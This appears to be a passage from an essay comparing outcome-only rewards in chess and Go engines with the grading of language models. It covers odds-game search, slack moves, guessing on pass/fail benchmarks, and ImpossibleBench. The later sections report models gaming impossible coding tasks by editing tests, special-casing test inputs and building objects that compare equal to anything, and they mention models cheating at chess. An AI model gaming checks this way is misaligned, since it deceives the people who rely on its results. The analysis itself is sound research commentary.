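In an odds game, the stronger player starts without a piece. Giving up a knight is such a large handicap that an engine expecting perfect replies rates every move as losing. That rating is probably correct if both sides play well, but it doesn't help the engine choose a move.

Suppose Leela is a knight down. One move leads to exchanges, after which the opponent needs 3 more accurate moves to win. Another keeps the pieces on but gives up a pawn, after which the opponent needs 20. For simplicity, suppose also that any inaccuracy saves the game for Leela.

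| Chance that the opponent finds each move | Leela saves the game after exchanges | Leela saves the game with the pieces on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 3% | 18% |
| 97% | 9% | 46% |

Against a perfect opponent, exchanging pieces and sacrificing the pawn are equally bad, and a material count would favor the exchanges because they lose no further material. Against a fallible opponent, the sacrifice is much better. In *GM David Navara*, his account of an odds match, Sadler (2024) similarly writes that the player giving odds often has to accept a worse position, perhaps by sacrificing more pawns, to maintain tension.

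Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run Leela's odds bots, discussed a choice between two moves for Black in a lost position in the TalkChess thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). One move gave up a rook, and the other allowed a hidden checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss. When another member pointed out that Black was lost either way, Kaufman replied that giving up the rook was like resigning, whereas after the other move White would still have to find a few good moves. He prefers a move with a 1% chance of saving the game to one with a 0.001% chance.

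Unlike AlphaGo's threats in game 4, his preferred move has a refutation that is hard to see.

### From contempt to odds networks

The first odds bot appeared in November 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site, and used an ordinary Leela network with contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives the bot's assumed ratings as 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human. By the Elo formula, with a 500-point gap Leela would score about 95% in games without odds.

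This worked fairly well when the missing piece was a knight and badly for some other pieces. An ordinary network learns from games that begin with all the pieces, and when it started without a bishop it seemed to "hallucinate" the bishop "back into existence", according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). It neglected pawn weaknesses that the missing bishop could no longer cover.

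Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. The training games were knight-odds games between the old contempt version and an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The side with fewer pieces often won these games, so the networks learned position values that a knight deficit no longer always pushed toward a loss. Training also changed their priors, which contempt could not do, and they chose reasonable moves with fewer simulations. KataGo similarly learns handicap play from games between players of unequal strength.

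### Keeping the opponent's mistakes in the search

More searching can still make an odds engine weaker. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela won against a fixed opponent after starting without its queen:

| Simulations per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

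As an ordinary search gets longer, weak replies make up a smaller share of it, so the opponent in the search tree plays better and better. Leela evaluates every move as closer to losing, and its play becomes more like a normal engine's. For this reason its programmers had limited the search to about 800 simulations at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

Joshi's method, search-contempt, uses the ordinary selection formula throughout for Leela's own moves. For the opponent's moves, it uses that formula only until a position has had a set number of visits, N_scl, and then picks each reply at random, in proportion to the visits that reply had at that point. If N_scl is 100 and a reply had 7 of those visits, it gets about 7% of all later ones, however bad it turns out to be. A longer search therefore improves Leela's moves but leaves the opponent as fallible as it was after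 a short search.

This method deliberately uses the averaging that probably contributed to AlphaGo's bad threats. If the search froze the share of ignored threats in the earlier example at 7%, it would rate the threat above the quiet move however long it ran. Playing the threat would be a mistake against an opponent who always answers it. The method works to the extent that real opponents make mistakes about as often as the frozen replies assume.

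Search-contempt also weakens play in ordinary chess. Joshi had Leela play itself with both sides using the method, at 1,000 simulations per move and 100 games per setting. Most games were drawn when N_scl was very high, which amounts to ordinary search. About half had a winner when N_scl was between 5 and 8, but the quality of play fell because both sides played moves that only worked against a weak opponent. Joshi reports, however, that the method gained about 150 Elo in odds games against people online.

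The operators have also begun to make the bots search more deeply once a position is no longer objectively lost. Morandin and colleagues had suggested a similar switch for SAI. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) credits recent search changes with rapid progress.

### Results against masters

Before the odds bots, grandmasters usually beat engines that gave them a knight. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches against the engine Komodo between 2020 and 2022, played with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move. The grandmasters won all four, by scores from 4-2 to 5-1.

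The table shows Leela's results in later matches. A clock of 3+2 means three minutes a player, with two seconds added per move.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Clock | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 2, 2, 6 |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 |
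| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 |

Leela used an ordinary network with contempt against Navara and a specialized network in the later matches. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores against Navara and Liang, and Marcogio9 gives the unofficial score against Lenderman. Kaufman reported the other scores on TalkChess, the one against Nakamura in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and the rest in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). He has an interest in the bots' success, but the games are public on Lichess.

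The matches against Navara and Liang give the best comparison of the two networks, because the players had almost the same rating. In games at 3+2, Navara scored 4.5 points out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, the bot improved by about 430 points. This figure is rough because it comes from only 16 games, and part of the difference may come from preparation. Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games, and in the match he chose simple positions, exchanged queens when he could and kept his king safe.

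Nakamura's score of 12.5% was good. According to Kaufman, players in the world top 50 had scored only 4%, without a win, in 80 earlier games against the same version. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later lost at rook odds too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

The human players did much better with more time, which is consistent with the table of accurate moves. If the extra time raises a player's accuracy from 97% to 99% per move, Leela's chance of saving the game with the pieces on falls from 46% to 18%. Benjamin, rated 2473, beat Leela in a match with an hour per player, although Liang, rated more than 200 points higher, had lost at faster speeds. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the operators raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 simulations, and Leela then won one game and drew the rest. Kaufman says the improvement could be a coincidence.

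In a larger test at slow speeds, held in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook. Its human opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and their average rating was 2166, about the level of a strong club player. Leela moved at blitz speed and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In each of its losses, the opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Lichess with Stockfish. Kaufman estimates that, at the opponents' time control, rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2400 and knight odds for one rated about 2600.

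In March 2026 Leela began playing at odds of its queen for the opponent's knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore it over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won by 20 points to 14. Leela often played for closed positions, where opponents struggled to use their extra material without giving some of it back, and they needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

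Players found it fairly easy to draw against Leela by repeating moves. When Leela is far behind, its estimate of the position is lower than the value of a draw, so it allows the repetition. That estimate assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it is too pessimistic against weaker players. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% at rook odds, so a draw from an average position was about a fifth of a point less than it could expect by playing on. A lower draw score would make Leela play on, but would turn some of those draws into losses against an opponent like Xiong.

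## What the case shows about rewards that look only at outcomes

Four claims about outcome-only rewards follow from these engines' games, though each needs some qualification. Developers also often train or grade language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on pass-or-fail tests, but it is less clear how far the claims apply to those models.

### When the result is nearly settled, the reward does not determine the play

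The best evidence for this claim comes from SAI's matches against its weakest opponent. When SAI played White, a mild preference for points, switched on only when it was ahead, left its number of wins about the same but increased its average winning margin by about ten points. A reward based only on outcomes is practically the same for both ways of playing.

When two moves have the same expected reward, these engines choose between them mostly by the policy prior. Training can also make the prior worse. AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the prior at the start of each self-play search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search tries unexpected moves. In a close game, the search soon finds that a bad move has a low value and gives it few further visits. When every move has the same value, about a quarter of the visits follow the noise, and a network that learns its prior from the visits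 learns to copy those visits too.

Wu removes many of these extra visits from KataGo's training data because most moves the noise promotes are bad. An engine's habits in won positions can therefore drift toward random play if nothing corrects them.

A small addition to the reward can have a large effect in such positions, because many moves have almost the same chance of winning. With KataGo's score utility, for example, the engine needs much less search to reject a slack move when it is far ahead. An accidental addition, such as a slight bias in the evaluation, would have just as much effect.

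The claim depends on the engine's estimate of the result, which can be wrong. KataGo's winrate stayed above 99% while an attacker was surrounding its ring of stones. In those games the reward barely affected KataGo's choice of move when that choice still mattered a great deal.

### A pass mark makes an agent cautious above it and reckless below it

Engines played differently when researchers moved or removed the score threshold for a win. Leela Zero Score was rewarded for its margin instead, and it lost balanced games by attacking for a bigger win. SAI kept a threshold, but at its most extreme setting the threshold moved so that every position looked level, and SAI then lost almost every game as Black against equal opponents.

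Wu notes that in many strategy games, strong human players also prefer simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing. He gives this as one reason KataGo's network has layers that summarize the whole board, since the right local move can depend on who is ahead elsewhere. Without these layers, KataGo needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. The layers also help with ko fights, so the figure does not measure the value of changing style with the score.

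However, the claim is true only fairly close to the pass mark. Far above or below it, risk hardly changes the chance of winning, so the player is closer to indifferent than to cautious or reckless.

"Reckless" is also the wrong word for a gamble that offers the best chance of winning, such as the complicated game in Wu's forum example. It better describes AlphaGo's easily refuted threats in game 4 against Lee Sedol.

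### Slack moves are mistakes only by a standard that the reward left out

A half-point win earned AlphaGo the full reward, so a slack move that left the win certain was not a mistake by that standard. The people who objected to such moves wanted something else from the engine. Morandin and colleagues hoped that SAI, for teaching as well as competition, could learn to choose "optimal moves with humans even when it is winning", meaning the moves that keep the most points. Wu added the score utility to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and playing with a handicap.

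A simple check is to ask whether someone who cared only about winning would object to the move. They probably wouldn't object to AlphaGo's move 264 in game 5 against Lee. They would object to the ko threats it wasted in game 4, and may also object to the points Zen gave up before losing to Park Junghwan.

The claim therefore holds when the engine's estimate is right, and fails when the engine misjudges the position or its search stops too soon.

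### The repair needed a second measure that most tasks lack

The margin in Go has three properties that make it a good second measure:

- It is cheap. A program can count it at the end of every game. KataGo has to play its training games to the end, but Wu reports that this costs only slightly more than resigning.
- It is true. An engine cannot raise its count without holding more of the board.
- It is closely tied to winning, because the winner is the player with the higher total.

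Predicting the margin also helps an engine learn. Without the score and ownership targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu suggests that, in general, a network will probably learn a target better if it also predicts the smaller events that make it up. A task can have such events to predict even if it has nothing safe to maximize.

Chess has no measure as good as the score margin in Go. Counting material is easy and accurate, but giving up a piece is sometimes the best way to win. Leela's programmers instead based a bonus on the length of the game, and kept it small.

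Even in Go, maximizing the margin is a poor replacement for maximizing the chance of winning. Leela Zero Score was far weaker than engines that learned from wins, and KataGo's score utility is safe partly because it is limited in size. An agent that collects points without such a limit can neglect the goal, as a boat-racing program did in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The program played CoastRunners, a boat race that most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

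DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based". Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a potential-based reward for moving from state s to state s' has the form

F = Φ(s') - Φ(s)

where Φ is some measure of progress. If Φ were the distance covered along the course, the boat would gain points by moving forward and lose the same number by moving back. A full circle would earn nothing.

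A potential-based reward would not have repaired slack moves, however, because it leaves the best behavior unchanged. If several moves lead to a certain win, an outcome-only reward makes them equally good, and they would still be equally good with a potential-based reward added. KataGo's score utility is designed to change which moves are best. It avoids the boat's failure because the points count only once, in the final result, and can never outweigh the win.

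OpenAI also suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. AlphaGo learned its policy prior from human games, but it still made its threats in game 4.

### Guessing on pass/fail tests

In most tests, a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading rewards guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

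The argument holds however unsure the model is, because an answer that might be right has a higher expected score than an abstention. The team examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

A Go engine that maximizes its chance of winning also never gains by resigning, because even a 5% chance of winning is better than a certain loss. AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance fell to 5% only because its programmers added a rule.

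Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a test should encourage answers only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 - t) points. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p - (1 - p) · t/(1 - t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of a 5% guess and of an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

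| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 5% guess | 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | -0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | -2.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | -8.50 | -1.00 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving t points for abstaining creates the same incentive as the penalty. When t is 0.5, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores half a point and a wrong answer scores 0, like a win, a draw and a loss in a chess tournament. A model should then abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%, just as a chess player should accept a draw when they expect to score less than half a point by playing on.

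The 2026 paper also gives evidence that accuracy scores can favor a model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The team then tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

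These results show that pass/fail scores favor guessing, but not that such scores taught the models to guess. Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions after this stage. They argue that models still invent answers after later training because of pass/fail grading.

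The experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward during training by giving models credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the argument about incentives, although changing the reward could reduce guessing even if the original reward didn't cause it.

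A fixed penalty has the same drawback as a value network trained at one komi. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty sets a single confidence threshold, and so gives only one trade-off between answering more questions and being accurate. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that one model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. KataGo similarly receives the komi as an input and can play at many komi values. In both cases, the program still has to estimate its own chances well.

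### Tasks with no honest solution

A model that cannot pass a test honestly is like an engine in a lost game. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks that they could not honestly complete. It changed the automatic tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, to contradict the written instructions.

The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer, so a test that required a function to return 4 might now require 5. The "conflicting" version added a second test that required a different answer from the first, so no ordinary program could satisfy both. The models were told to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant that a model had taken a shortcut.

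GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the result on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both succeeded.

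The cheating rate depended heavily on the circumstances. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are smaller, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On the conflicting tasks from the same benchmark, it cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Passing meant the same thing in each case, so knowing that a model is scored pass/fail is not enough to predict how often it will cheat.

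Giving the models a way to stop also helped. When Zhong and colleagues let them flag a task for a human and end the attempt, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option resembles credit for saying "I don't know", but the team changed only the instructions and the available actions, and did not train any model with a different reward.

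Letting models submit several times, with feedback on the tests they had failed, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. This fits the comparison with a game engine that takes more risks when it is behind.

Models also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. This is weak evidence against the idea that a model cheats more when its honest chances are lower, because none of the altered tasks could be passed honestly. The team also points out that even a shortcut through a difficult task may require understanding a lot of code.

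Researchers have also seen language models cheat when losing at chess, something a Go engine cannot do because it can only choose among legal moves.

### Where the comparison stops

The evidence linking slack and desperate moves to outcome-only rewards is strongest for games. Morandin and colleagues attribute slack moves to the winrate being flat in decided positions, and Pasqualini and colleagues prove that, in games with chance, maximizing the chance of winning makes a losing player seek variance. Kalai and colleagues similarly link guessing by language models to pass/fail grading. None of this work shows that a model that guesses has learned the same thing as an engine that gambles.

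The link to cheating on impossible tasks is only an analogy. Zhong and colleagues classify the behavior as a form of "in-context reward hacking", in which a model treats passing the tests as its goal while it works. They suspect that models cheat more with tools because their training mostly involved tools, but they do not trace the cheating to outcome-only rewards. Language models also train in several stages with different objectives, so it is harder to attribute a habit to one reward than it is for AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing for wins.

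The most important difference is that winning is the true goal of a Go game, whereas passing a test only stands in for writing code that works. A longer search makes a Go engine less likely to play a refutable threat, but in programming, greater ability can also make a model better at finding shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

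Adding a second measure to a programming test is therefore harder than adding points to Go. The number of tests passed is easy to count, but a model that can edit the tests can change that number. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks, but some other shortcuts still worked.

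Factual answers also have no equivalent of a game's margin, a final count that shows how large a win or loss was. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. A test could state a higher penalty for a wrong answer to the elevator question, but someone would have to decide how much higher.
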